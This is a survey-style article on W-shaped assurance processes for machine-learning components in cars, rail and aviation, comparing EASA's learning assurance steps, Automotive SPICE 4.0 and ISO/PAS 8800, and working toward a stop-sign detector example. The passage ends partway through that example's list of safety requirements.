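# The W-shaped assurance process for AI outside aviation: cars, trains, process plants and other safety domains

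## The V-model, learned components and the W-shaped process

The W-shaped process is a sequence of steps for developing and checking a system in which one part has learned its behaviour from data. It adds a second V to the V-model, a development process that engineers have long used for safety-critical systems. The second V covers the learned part's data, training and testing. The best-known version comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A W-model for deep learning in cars came earlier, and engineers in other sectors have since adapted the V-model in similar ways.

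All these processes support lifecycle-based assurance, which means confidence in a system based on evidence about how people developed, checked and maintained it. Testing cannot cover every situation that a train or a chemical plant will meet, so regulators also examine these steps. How useful the evidence is for a learned component depends on what each step can deliver.

### The V-model

The left arm of a V-model runs down from the needs of the whole system to the details of the code. The right arm runs back up through tests, with a level of testing for each level of specification on the left. The V-model followed the older waterfall model, in which each phase had to end before the next could begin. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) describes the V-model as the current standard in aircraft development.

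In a V-model for train door software, the left arm might start with the requirement that no passenger door opens while the train is moving. One level down, engineers turn this into a software requirement that the door-release signal stays off while the measured speed is above 3 km/h. A designer assigns the comparison to one function, and a programmer writes it in perhaps two lines of code. On the way back up, a unit test feeds the function speeds of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 km/h. An integration test then connects it to the real speed sensor and door controller, and finally somebody presses the door button on a moving train. An assessor can trace either line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there.

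Verification checks that a product matches its specification, while validation checks that both the specification and the product meet the real need. Suppose the specification lets the doors open at 2 km/h, but a passenger can fall and be hurt at that speed. The door software would pass every verification test, and only validation would reveal that the speed threshold is too high.

In machine learning, developers use a "validation data set" to compare candidate models during training, which is neither of the two checks above. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a founding document by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, also mixes the terms. It calls one step "learning process validation" in its text and "learning process verification" in its diagram.

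### What a learned component breaks

Suppose the same train gets a camera and a neural network that detects people on the track ahead. The V-model depends on someone being able to write down the required behaviour before building the system. One sentence was enough for the doors, but nobody can state in terms of pixels what a person looks like. Cima and colleagues describe supervised learning as using example pairs $(x, f(x))$ to search for an approximation to a function $f$ that is too complex to implement easily. Much of the specification then consists of these examples, and a situation missing from them is missing from the specification too.

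The V-model also assumes that requirements divide into smaller ones. "Detect a person at 200 metres" does not divide into separate requirements for coats, legs and individual layers of the network. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements. Between the top-level requirement and the network's millions of numerical weights, there is little for an intermediate test to check.

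Traceability from code to requirement is also lost. A neural network's code consists mostly of matrix multiplications that would look the same if the network detected different objects. Its behaviour depends mainly on the weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. A reviewer can read every line of code without learning whether the network misses a child in a dark coat. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is standard for conventional software, but it adds little here because a single image runs nearly all of the code.

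### EASA's process, step by step

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, divides the work into steps with numbered objectives for each. The goal is "learning assurance", which means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and handles new data. EASA calls the component an "AI/ML constituent" and includes in it the ordinary software that prepares the model's input and processes its output.

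The W descends from the requirements through the data to training, then rises to the test of the trained model. It descends again to implementation and rises through tests of the inference model, which is the trained model as it runs on the target hardware. Conventional methods still cover the two outer tips of the W, and the parts of the system without a learned model go through an ordinary V in parallel.

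| Step | Input | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | System requirements; description of how and where people will use the system | Component requirements, operating conditions, data quality requirements | Expert review for correctness and completeness |
| Data management | Operating conditions, data quality requirements, raw data | Separate training, validation and test sets | Completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability, independence |
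| Learning process management | Component requirements and data sets | Choice of model, algorithm, metrics and training environment | Review of the choices; a numerical bound on generalisation |
| Training | Training and validation sets, chosen settings | Trained model and training records | Performance on the validation set; reproducibility |
| Learning process verification | Trained model and test set | Measured performance; description of the final model | Performance, stability and robustness against the requirements |
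| Implementation | Model description, limits of the target hardware | Inference model | Evidence that no conversion has changed the behaviour beyond set tolerances |
| Inference model verification | Inference model and test set | Measured performance of the inference model | Comparison with the trained model; stability and robustness again |
| Integration | Inference model, surrounding software, sensors | Component at work in its subsystem | Tests against requirements, on the target hardware and then with real interfaces |

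For the camera, the first step produces detection rates, response times and interfaces, along with the weather, light and speeds in which the component has to work. Later steps will add requirements that don't trace to any higher-level requirement, such as a minimum image contrast that emerges after a few rounds of training. EASA calls these derived requirements and expects the applicant (the company seeking approval) to pass them all back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This partly repairs the broken chain from requirement to code.

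Data management takes much of the effort. One way to judge completeness is to divide the space of operating conditions into boxes and count the data points in each, but ten parameters with five intervals each already give 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, boxes. For model evaluation, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which in the same example means 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations. Representativeness is a separate property, and means that the data follow the distribution the component will meet in use. Standard statistical tests can check this for a parameter such as image brightness, but EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images as a whole, because it is impossible to codify every possible background. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the training and validation sets. Ideally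 it consists of real data, with synthetic data where real data are hard to get.

Before training starts, the applicant has to state how far performance in operation may fall short of performance in development. If $E_{in}$ is the error on the training data and $E_{out}$ the expected error in operation, the generalisation gap is $G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$, and the applicant gives a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$ such that $P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$. Statistical learning theory offers formulas for this. One that EASA reproduces is

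$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how complex the patterns are that the family of models can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and 100 million training images, the bound comes out at about 0.23. A network that errs on 1 per cent of its training images could then err on 24 per cent in service without contradicting the formula. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonable, and points to bounds that developers can compute from a large test set instead.

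Training is a loop in which developers fit a model on the training set, measure its performance on the validation set, change the settings and repeat until the performance is good enough. Pruning the network or reducing its numerical precision afterwards is also part of this step if it may affect the model's behaviour, so that the test covers the changed model.

Developers first use the test set in learning process verification. Besides performance, they check stability, meaning that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. They also check robustness in adverse conditions such as snow, fog, inputs unlike the training data and "adversarial" inputs that an attacker might construct to mislead the model. If the results fall short, the developers return to the data or the training settings. Once they have used test results to guide a change, the test set may no longer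 be independent, and the applicant may need a new one. A second set of real images of people on railway tracks is hard to obtain.

In the implementation step, developers convert the trained model into an inference model that the on-board computer can run. They remove the parts needed only for training, convert file formats and choose the arithmetic the model will use. Conventional guidance covers much of this work, but EASA notes that graphics processors will need their own guidance, partly because the timing of their internal operations can vary. The next step is to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model, because even a different mathematical library can change the results.

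Integration adds the sensors and neighbouring subsystems back in. The learning part ends with a further check, which EASA calls "verification of verification". Applicants check whether the operating conditions were the right ones, whether the test set covers all of them, and whether the planned tests are complete. They can begin this check earlier, because the whole process is highly iterative. Christensen and colleagues report that, according to some critics, developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all.

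Issue 02 deals mainly with supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the correct answer. It also includes initial objectives for unsupervised learning, where only the test set needs labels, but none for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA accepts only models that developers have frozen before approval, and rules out learning during operation. The draft Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason over explicit knowledge).

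### The operational design domain and its two meanings

The operating conditions in the first row of the table are the closest thing a learned component has to a complete specification. An unsigned blog essay on the draft Issue 03, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA now calls these conditions a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor cannot trace a learned component's output back to a written rule, as they could with conventional software, but can at least establish that the output occurred inside the declared conditions.

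The usual name for such conditions is operational design domain (ODD), but its meaning varies between sectors, so guidance from one can mislead readers in another. SAE International and ISO, whose standards the car industry uses, define the ODD as the conditions for the whole automated driving system, such as motorways by day at up to 100 km/h. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and uses ODD only for those of the learned component. Christensen and colleagues point out this mismatch and add that, in the car industry, OD already means all possible operating conditions.

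The two ODDs can differ in content as well as in level. A component's ODD in EASA's sense contains parameters that a driver or dispatcher would not think of, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges are often narrower than the system's. In exceptional cases they are wider, because examples from outside the system's range can improve performance near its limits. A supplier might therefore include light fog in a camera's ODD even though the vehicle must not drive in fog. A car maker who reads "ODD" in the SAE sense would wrongly conclude that the vehicle may drive in light fog.

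Even a careful ODD can lack a relevant parameter. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that lie inside every declared range but belong outside the ODD because of such an omission. If nobody listed reflections on wet rails, for example, an image full of them counts as normal. Christensen and colleagues report that MLEAP, a research project EASA initiated to find methods for approving machine learning, found it challenging to define even the OD, because judging completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question. The framework in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) produced a more detailed component ODD for an airborne collision avoidance system than earlier attempts at the same task, which leaves less room for novelties but does not prove that none remain.

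### Integrity levels

How strictly a developer has to follow these steps depends on an integrity level, which engineers derive from the risk of a failure. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and industrial plants and railways have safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with D and 4 the strictest. Aviation uses the reverse order, so development assurance level A applies to functions whose failure would be catastrophic, while ASIL A is the least strict of the car levels.

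The level also determines whether a learned component is allowed at all. EASA will at first accept none at the two highest development assurance levels for aircraft or the two highest software levels for air traffic management. It will accept components that learn without supervision only at level D, far down the scale. EASA says that operational experience is limited and that there is not yet an accepted way to demonstrate compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It therefore does not yet consider completing the whole W-shaped process sufficient for the most critical functions.

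### Other processes called a W

The earliest W-model, Spillner's, deals with software testing, not machine learning. In a plain V, testers can do little until the programmers have finished. Spillner laid a second V of test activities over the first so that testing starts in parallel with development. Christensen and colleagues list "VV-model", "Double-V-model" and "Two-V-model" as other names for it, and mention a later variant for families of related software products.

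Lau and colleagues drew a W for software assembled from ready-made components. One V covers the development of a component, which then goes into a repository, and the other covers the system that uses it. Like Spillner's W, it assumes code written to a specification and has no place for data. Falcini and Lami's W-model, which brought deep learning into the car industry's V, includes data.

EASA's W-shaped process comes from a ten-month project with Daedalean that ended in March 2020 and used a visual landing aid as its example. The first V ends with a trained model, and the second V follows it and ends with that model running on its hardware. EASA renamed two steps when it adopted the process in its own guidance, as Cima and colleagues record. "Data verification" in the project's 2020 report, for example, became "independent data and learning verification". Christensen and colleagues at the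 German Aerospace Center (DLR), who propose extending the process into operation, date its first use outside aviation to a 2023 study of refuelling ships with liquefied natural gas.

### The aviation process in late 2026

EASA's process is not yet binding. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on trustworthiness. EASA presents it as its response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet replied to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. The comment period on the draft Issue 03 of the concept paper ended on 12 August. The industry standard that would supply much of the detail, known as ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at its European counterpart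 EUROCAE, is late or close to it. The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that same month, lists the standard as still under development. EUROCAE's working group page gives June 2027 as the target for several companion reports, including one on the gaps that reinforcement learning would leave in the standard.

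## How the car industry added a learning lifecycle to its V-model

Car makers and their suppliers can already use published documents on how to develop a learned component, while aviation's industry standard is still in preparation. Automotive SPICE, a model for grading how well a company develops software, has covered machine learning since version 4.0 of November 2023. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. Both extend the V-model. Researchers had spent several years before that working out where the V-model no longer suited learned components.

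### Falcini and Lami's W-model

Falcini and Lami, of Italy's National Research Council, published their W-model in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2017, about three years before EASA and Daedalean's report. The two most important standards for car software at the time were Automotive SPICE and ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means protection against harm from malfunctions. Both relied on the V-model, and neither had provisions for deep learning. Developers of neural networks usually started from an algorithm that had worked on a similar problem, then trained, measured and adjusted it. Falcini and Lami argued that the car industry needed a controlled development process as well as good benchmark results.

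Falcini and Lami's W treats data as something engineers develop, as they do software. A network's behaviour comes partly from an architecture that people design and partly from training on examples, so they called the method "programming by example". They joined a V for data to the usual V for software, so that designing and creating the training, validation and test sets became separate development phases. They then mapped the software processes of Automotive SPICE 3.0 onto the W and suggested that the same approach might work for ISO 26262. The article describes the concept in two pages and gives no example of a component developed this way.

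In Falcini and Lami's W, one V covers work on software and the other covers work on data, whereas the two Vs in EASA's W are successive phases of development. Falcini and Lami do not discuss converting a trained model to run on the car's computer, which is the main subject of EASA's second V.

### What carried over from ISO 26262

A year later, in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement. They used the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced. They considered only learned components inside a conventionally designed system, which excluded "end-to-end" driving, where one network learns the whole path from sensors to steering. They found that the standard rests on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable.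 This is lifecycle-based assurance in its simplest form, with no need to measure an error rate.

The standard spells out this rigour in 83 methods, from naming conventions to fault injection, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much would survive if developers had no complete specification, or if they had a model whose workings people cannot interpret. For each ASIL $a$, they computed the share of usable methods as

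$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

where $R(m,a)$ is 1 if the standard recommends method $m$ and 2 if it highly recommends it, and $C(m)$ is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The averages over the four ASILs were as follows.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
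| A specification, but an uninterpretable model | 26% | 97% |

Verification is affected most by an opaque model because it includes inspections and walk-throughs, which require somebody to read the implementation. A tester can work with inputs and expected outputs alone, but needs a specification to know what to expect. A network that detects pedestrians is opaque and also lacks a specification. Salay and Czarnecki did not calculate that combined case, but its share cannot be higher than the lower figure in each column, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain.

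The requirements on fault tolerance carried over almost unchanged. A range check on a component's output works whether the component was programmed or trained. The requirement to test in conditions close to the real vehicle's also carried over, and became more important because a network can adapt to peculiarities of its training environment. The coding guidelines and design principles mostly did not carry over, because they include rules such as limits on pointers and a ban on unconditional jumps, and trained weights contain no pointers or jumps.

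Salay and Czarnecki amended three requirements. The main change was to the safety requirements, which the standard expects to be complete. Since nobody can completely specify a pedestrian, they asked instead for the strongest partial specification available, together with a specification of the data set. A partial specification can be a necessary condition, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or a sufficient condition, such as that anything upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, is a pedestrian. It can also be an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. For example, if $F$ is the classifier and $g$ shifts an image by one pixel, then $F(g(I)) = F(I)$ must hold for every image $I$.

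Such rules apply to every possible image, not just those in a data set. The rule about arms and legs relies on the word "leg", which is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". The rule about the one-pixel shift avoids this problem but captures much less of what a pedestrian is. The other two amendments concern coverage. Developers must check that the requirements cover the whole range of inputs. If they add test cases because the existing ones exercise too little of the implementation, the new cases must meet the data set requirements.

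There were also twelve new requirements. The first applies before any training starts: if an ordinary program can do the job acceptably, the developers must write one. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs learning, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, and a car that only has to avoid collisions may need only the latter. Three requirements cover collecting data, verifying it and measuring its uncertainty. Two cover the choice of model, with a preference for interpretable ones, and one requires that the features a model uses have a causal connection with its output. The average brightness of an image, for example, would not be an acceptable feature even if it correlated with pedestrians in some data set. Two requirements cover training, and two cover validation and splitting the data. The last requires developers to find out why a test passed or failed, because a network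 may give the right answer for the wrong reason.

The remaining conflict concerned failed tests. Under ISO 26262, every failed software test is serious at every ASIL, because a programmer can correct any error that is found. A network normally gets part of its test set wrong, and retraining it to correct its answer for one image may change its answer for another. The standard does accept a very low failure rate in hardware, where random failures are unavoidable. Salay and Czarnecki similarly proposed a maximum error rate for learned components, depending on the safety requirement and its ASIL. If training could not bring the error rate down to that maximum, the surrounding architecture would have to reduce it.

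### Machine learning in Automotive SPICE 4.0

The German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes Automotive SPICE, which car makers use to judge their suppliers. An assessor gives each of a supplier's processes a capability level from 0 ("incomplete") to 5 ("innovating"). To reach a level, a process must meet more than 50 per cent of that level's requirements and more than 85 per cent of those for the lower levels. The levels describe how a supplier works, so two suppliers with the same levels can deliver detectors of very different quality.

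UL's *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide* sets out the processes of version 4.0. Four of them, MLE.1 to MLE.4, form a new group called machine learning engineering. A supporting process, SUP.11, handles the data. All five belong to the "flex scope", which assessors use only when the project needs it.

In MLE.1, engineers turn the software requirements into requirements for the learned component. These include data requirements, which list relevant characteristics, such as weather and road surface, and their expected distributions. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement in both directions. The guide repeats its general warning that a traceability link between two documents does not mean that their contents agree.

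MLE.2 covers the architecture, meaning the model and the software that prepares its input and processes its output. The team sets starting values and ranges for the hyperparameters (settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate). It also sets targets for memory and computing time. The documentation may describe layers but need not describe individual neurons. The old chain of specifications stops at about this point, because there is no equivalent of the detailed design from which a programmer would write each unit of code.

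Training takes place in MLE.3. The team first defines entry and exit criteria and decides how to select the data, then optimises the model until it meets the requirements and the exit criteria. According to a note, "validation" here means tuning hyperparameters, while VAL.1 is the separate process for validating the finished product.

In MLE.4, the team tests the model using only data sets that it did not use for training. A test scenario combines values for all the listed characteristics, such as sunny weather on a gravel road, and the team specifies how often each scenario should occur in the test set. The number of combinations grows as fast as in EASA's boxes of operating conditions, but Automotive SPICE has no rule like EASA's for covering all pairs. After testing the trained model, the team derives the "deployed model" (EASA's "inference model") from it and tests that too. The deployed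 model then goes to the software engineers for integration, on the right arm of the ordinary V.

SUP.11 supplies the data for both training and testing. The team sets up a data management system, defines quality criteria such as consistent labelling, collects and annotates the raw data, and checks the result by sampling or statistics. It also monitors the sources for changes. Falcini and Lami's proposal gave data its own V, whereas Automotive SPICE includes the data requirements in MLE.1 and treats most of the remaining data work as support for the other processes.

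None of this is a safety process. The pocket guide has a table showing how strongly each process supports compliance with ISO 26262, with a dash for the five machine learning processes. MLE.4 mentions safety only in a note that teams might use additional data sets for special purposes such as "assurance of safety, fairness, robustness".

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is entirely about safety. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

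ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two other standards and adapts both to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where the system causes harm without breaking because its specification or performance falls short, as when a camera cannot make out an obstacle against a low sun. ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI systems outside that scope, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

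ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 can cover different parts of the same AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. If the estimate is badly wrong, the battery can overcharge and catch fire. The model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 covers a simple voltage and temperature monitor, as well as the conventional software that prepares the model's input, even though that software is part of the same AI system. The estimator has no camera or radar, so its developers don't need ISO 21448, but a pedestrian detector would need all three documents.

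This division of labour can mislead developers about which components need attention. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Qualcomm, gives an example. A car is meant to offer hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving there too. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 assigns this event no ASIL, because the situation is rare and the driver is still responsible. ISO 21448 requires further assessment of the same event, because severe injuries are possible and the driver may fail to prevent them. A team that looked only at the ISO 26262 result would conclude that the perception software was not a safety matter, and might never consult ISO/PAS 8800.

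### The AI safety lifecycle

Abbaspour and colleagues describe the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as iterative and based on the V-model. It starts one level above the learned component, with safety requirements that engineers working to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 take from the vehicle's hazard analysis. That analysis is outside the specification's scope. The AI team refines these requirements for the component, chooses a technology and an architecture, prepares the data, trains the model, and verifies and validates the result. This work is accompanied by safety analysis and an assurance argument, which is a structured case for why the remaining risk is acceptable. The last phase is operation, which includes monitoring the system in the field and approving it again if it is modified.

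*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the requirements of the main phases and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The first step is to define the "input space", which has two parts in his example. One describes the world in which the vehicle drives and follows the ISO format for an operational design domain (ODD). The other describes the data that reach the component, such as image size and resolution. Together, they cover much of what EASA includes in the ODD of a learned component, and the term "input space" avoids confusion between the EASA and ISO meanings of "ODD".

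Each refined requirement must be traceable to its origin, which can be a higher-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. EASA treats a minimum image contrast as a derived requirement. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team could therefore trace it to the failure it prevents, which is the network missing people in low-contrast images.

If the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of its input space, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. Skoglund and colleagues explain that those engineers can then restrict the conditions in which the function operates, or add redundancy or a second type of sensor. In a classical V-model, a component that fails its requirements goes back to its developers, but ISO/PAS 8800 allows for the possibility that more development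 will not help and that the rest of the vehicle has to change instead.

For testing, ISO/PAS 8800 relies heavily on ISO 26262. Developers are to derive test cases with the methods that ISO 26262 lists for ordinary software: requirements analysis, classes of equivalent inputs, boundary values, and experience-based guesses about where errors are likely. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki judged these four methods directly applicable to learned components, provided that a partial specification exists. ISO/PAS 8800 also has an annex with its own analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

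### The dataset lifecycle

The larger lifecycle contains a smaller one for data, which runs from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance, with a safety analysis alongside. Apart from the maintenance and the safety analysis, the data lifecycle is a V, and it gives data the status that Falcini and Lami had wanted it to have.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes each of these blocks. The requirements specify how diverse and complete the data must be, and of what quality. The design sets out how the team will collect or generate the data and what metadata each item will carry. Verification then checks the finished dataset against its specification, partly with automatic tools, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. If the requirements call for 20 per cent of the images to show roads at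 night, for example, a dataset with that share passes verification. But it should fail validation if all the night images come from well-lit city streets and the car will also drive on dark country roads.

In the safety analysis, an analyst looks for ways a shortcoming in the data could lead the component to violate a safety requirement. In this example, the analyst would start from the missing country roads, ask what the detector might overlook there, and specify a countermeasure such as additional recordings. Hawkins adds that each dataset requirement must be traceable to the safety requirements for the AI system. When a safety requirement changes, the team can then tell which data it must collect or label again.

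In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found that the car industry's AI standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much depends on data and in covering the whole lifecycle. Their survey appeared in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses both points, at least in its text, through its dataset lifecycle and its clause on operation.

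### The car documents beside EASA's process

The table takes the steps of EASA's W in order and adds three activities that ISO/PAS 8800 treats in clauses of their own.

| EASA's W-shaped process | Automotive SPICE 4.0 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | MLE.1 | Clause 9: AI safety requirements, input space |
| Data management | Data requirements in MLE.1; SUP.11 | Clause 11: dataset lifecycle |
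| Learning process management | MLE.2; training approach in MLE.3 | Clause 10: choice of technology and architecture; clause 15: confidence in tools |
| Training | MLE.3 | Part of the design phase |
| Learning process verification | MLE.4: test of the trained model | Clause 12: component testing |
| Implementation | MLE.4: derivation of the deployed model | Assessment of differences between development and target environments |
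| Inference model verification | MLE.4: test of the deployed model | Component and integration testing in clause 12, with no step of its own |
| Integration | Ordinary software and system integration | Clause 12: integration and safety validation |
| Safety analysis, in the assessment of the whole system | None specific to machine learning | Clause 13, plus the safety analysis of data sets |
| Evidence against numbered objectives | Capability levels | Clause 8: assurance argument |
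| Operation, outside the W | Monitoring of data sources in SUP.11 | Clause 14 |

Automotive SPICE is closest to EASA in the sequence of engineering steps, including the separate tests before and after conversion. However, its processes do not vary with the risk of a failure, so a supplier follows the same five for a component that recognises voice commands as for one that triggers the emergency brake. Unlike EASA, it also does not require a bound on the generalisation gap.

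ISO/PAS 8800 covers more of a component's life than either of the others, but it is less specific about how much assurance is enough. ISO explains in the introduction that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for a safety argument that each project has to build. It also does not work out how its steps relate to the ASIL of the function.

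Another gap is at the start of the lifecycle. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. For level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions while the driver does something else, nobody has done this, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 provide no method for it. A team could therefore follow every later step correctly and still be working towards an arbitrary error rate.

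*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined how far ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 would help a car maker put a language model into a vehicle. It focused on value alignment (whether the model acts as people intend) and on the delay before the model responds. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and the paper concluded that the solutions in both documents are incomplete for language models.

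EASA's process stops at integration. It has detailed objectives for data quality but no separate safety analysis of a data set, so the assessment of the whole system has to cover which missing images could hurt somebody. Its strongest part is the step from the trained model to the hardware. One reason, according to EASA and Daedalean's second report as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), is that the environment in which the model finally runs resembles classical avionics, apart from the special hardware that neural networks may need. Aviation already had strict rules for avionics, and the second V could build on them.

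### Borrowed or independent?

Despite the similarities between the car industry's approach and aviation's, Falcini and Lami could not have copied their W from aviation, because theirs came first. There is also no sign that aviation copied the car industry. EASA presents its W as a finding of its first project with Daedalean and as an adaptation of the classical V.

ISO could have borrowed from EASA's W for ISO/PAS 8800, since the W had been public for more than a year when Simkin (2021) described the specification as an internal draft in December 2021. But the specification's table of related publications contains only ISO documents, some of them joint with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO says the specification is closely related to one of these, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions that applies to all industries. The table is not a full bibliography,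 so EASA could still have had some influence. The research literature is similar. Grundstein and colleagues, whose trial comes next, cite no EASA documents among their 21 references. Salay and Czarnecki drew on aerospace work on neural networks, but they wrote before EASA had a W.

Independent development is therefore the more likely explanation, and it doesn't require much coincidence. Both industries started from a V-model, and car safety uses the same approach of hazards, requirements and graded rigour as aviation and rail. Machine learning also dictates much of the order, since developers must collect data before training a model, and train it before converting it. The two approaches differ where these shared constraints left room for choice, with EASA using a numerical bound on generalisation and ISO/PAS 8800 using an assurance argument and a dataset V.

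### A trial in two vehicle developments

*Adaptation of the Automotive Product Development Process for AI Development* (Grundstein, Burger and Schöck, 2024) reports what happened when two projects used a car development process adapted for AI. One project developed a system to stabilise an electric trailer, and the other developed one to detect the state of charge of an electric car's battery. Both were part of veoPipe, a research project with German government funding. Grundstein, Burger and Schöck worked at a management consultancy that advises on such processes.

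They started from Automotive SPICE, which they counted among the standards that do not specifically address AI, although the edition they cite, 4.0, includes machine learning processes. In their version, software and AI development run as two parallel cycles, and the team continually integrates the results of one into the other. Before choosing AI, the team has to analyse whether it is necessary, much as in Salay and Czarnecki's gate. It then develops several candidate models in parallel and selects one by criteria fixed in advance, because nobody can reliably predict which will work best. After moving the model to the target hardware, the team tests its performance again and checks that the earlier explanation of its behaviour still holds. At the top level, they added continuous monitoring after release and secure disposal of data that is no longer needed.

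Grundstein and colleagues write that the trial "proved" an increase in reliability and functional safety. They give no measurements and did not compare the trial with a project that lacked the new process, so the paper does not support this claim, but its account of what went wrong is more useful.

Effort and duration were hard to estimate, which caused friction with customers who had scheduled classic gate reviews, where a project must deliver certain results by a certain date. In one case the team had to replace a processor it had already bought, because the requirements had changed so much during the iterations. The existing tools could not meet the demands for documentation and version control, and the training and validation data took far more time and storage than before.

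The teams also had trouble knowing when they were done. They lacked hard criteria for moving to the next phase, such as criteria for judging whether the training data were representative enough. With continuous monitoring, they found it extremely difficult to tell when they had met the standard's requirements. Grundstein and colleagues saw a risk that developers would protect themselves by doing far more than necessary.

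The paper concludes that most of these problems come from AI itself rather than the development process, and that models whose behaviour people can explain would have solved most of them. Explanations might well have saved iterations, as the paper reports, but it is less clear that they would have helped the teams judge when a data set was representative. In MLE.3, Automotive SPICE requires exit criteria for training but lets each project set them.

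## From a vehicle safety target to model requirements and training data

The teams in that trial could not tell when their training data were representative enough. A criterion for this has to come from what the vehicle must do to be safe, and the left arm of a V-model is supposed to derive data requirements from that. Hawkins worked through the whole derivation for a neural network that detects stop signs. His example makes a single pass through the lifecycle and omits some of the arithmetic, but it contains enough to check whether a network that met the lowest-level requirements would achieve the vehicle's safety target.

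### Three safety requirements for a stop-sign detector

The detector is part of a self-driving car. Software first cleans up the camera's images and may reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then draws a box around each object and labels it. The results and information from other channels go into a database of objects around the car, which a decision component uses to choose the car's actions. The detector can create a hazard by missing a sign, reporting one that isn't there or reporting one in the wrong place.

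The process starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which comes from an analysis in line with ISO 26262. Hawkins gives no value for this number. Dividing it by the number of stop signs along 1,000 miles of road gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. For example, if a car passes 100 stop signs and may miss one, the limit is 1 per cent.

The network, however, gives a separate answer for each video frame. Somebody therefore has to decide how many frames with a detection the decision component needs, and how far from the sign the car must be at that point, given its top speed and its braking on a bad road. From these considerations, Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

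- SR1: the component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: false detections stay below a limit, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.
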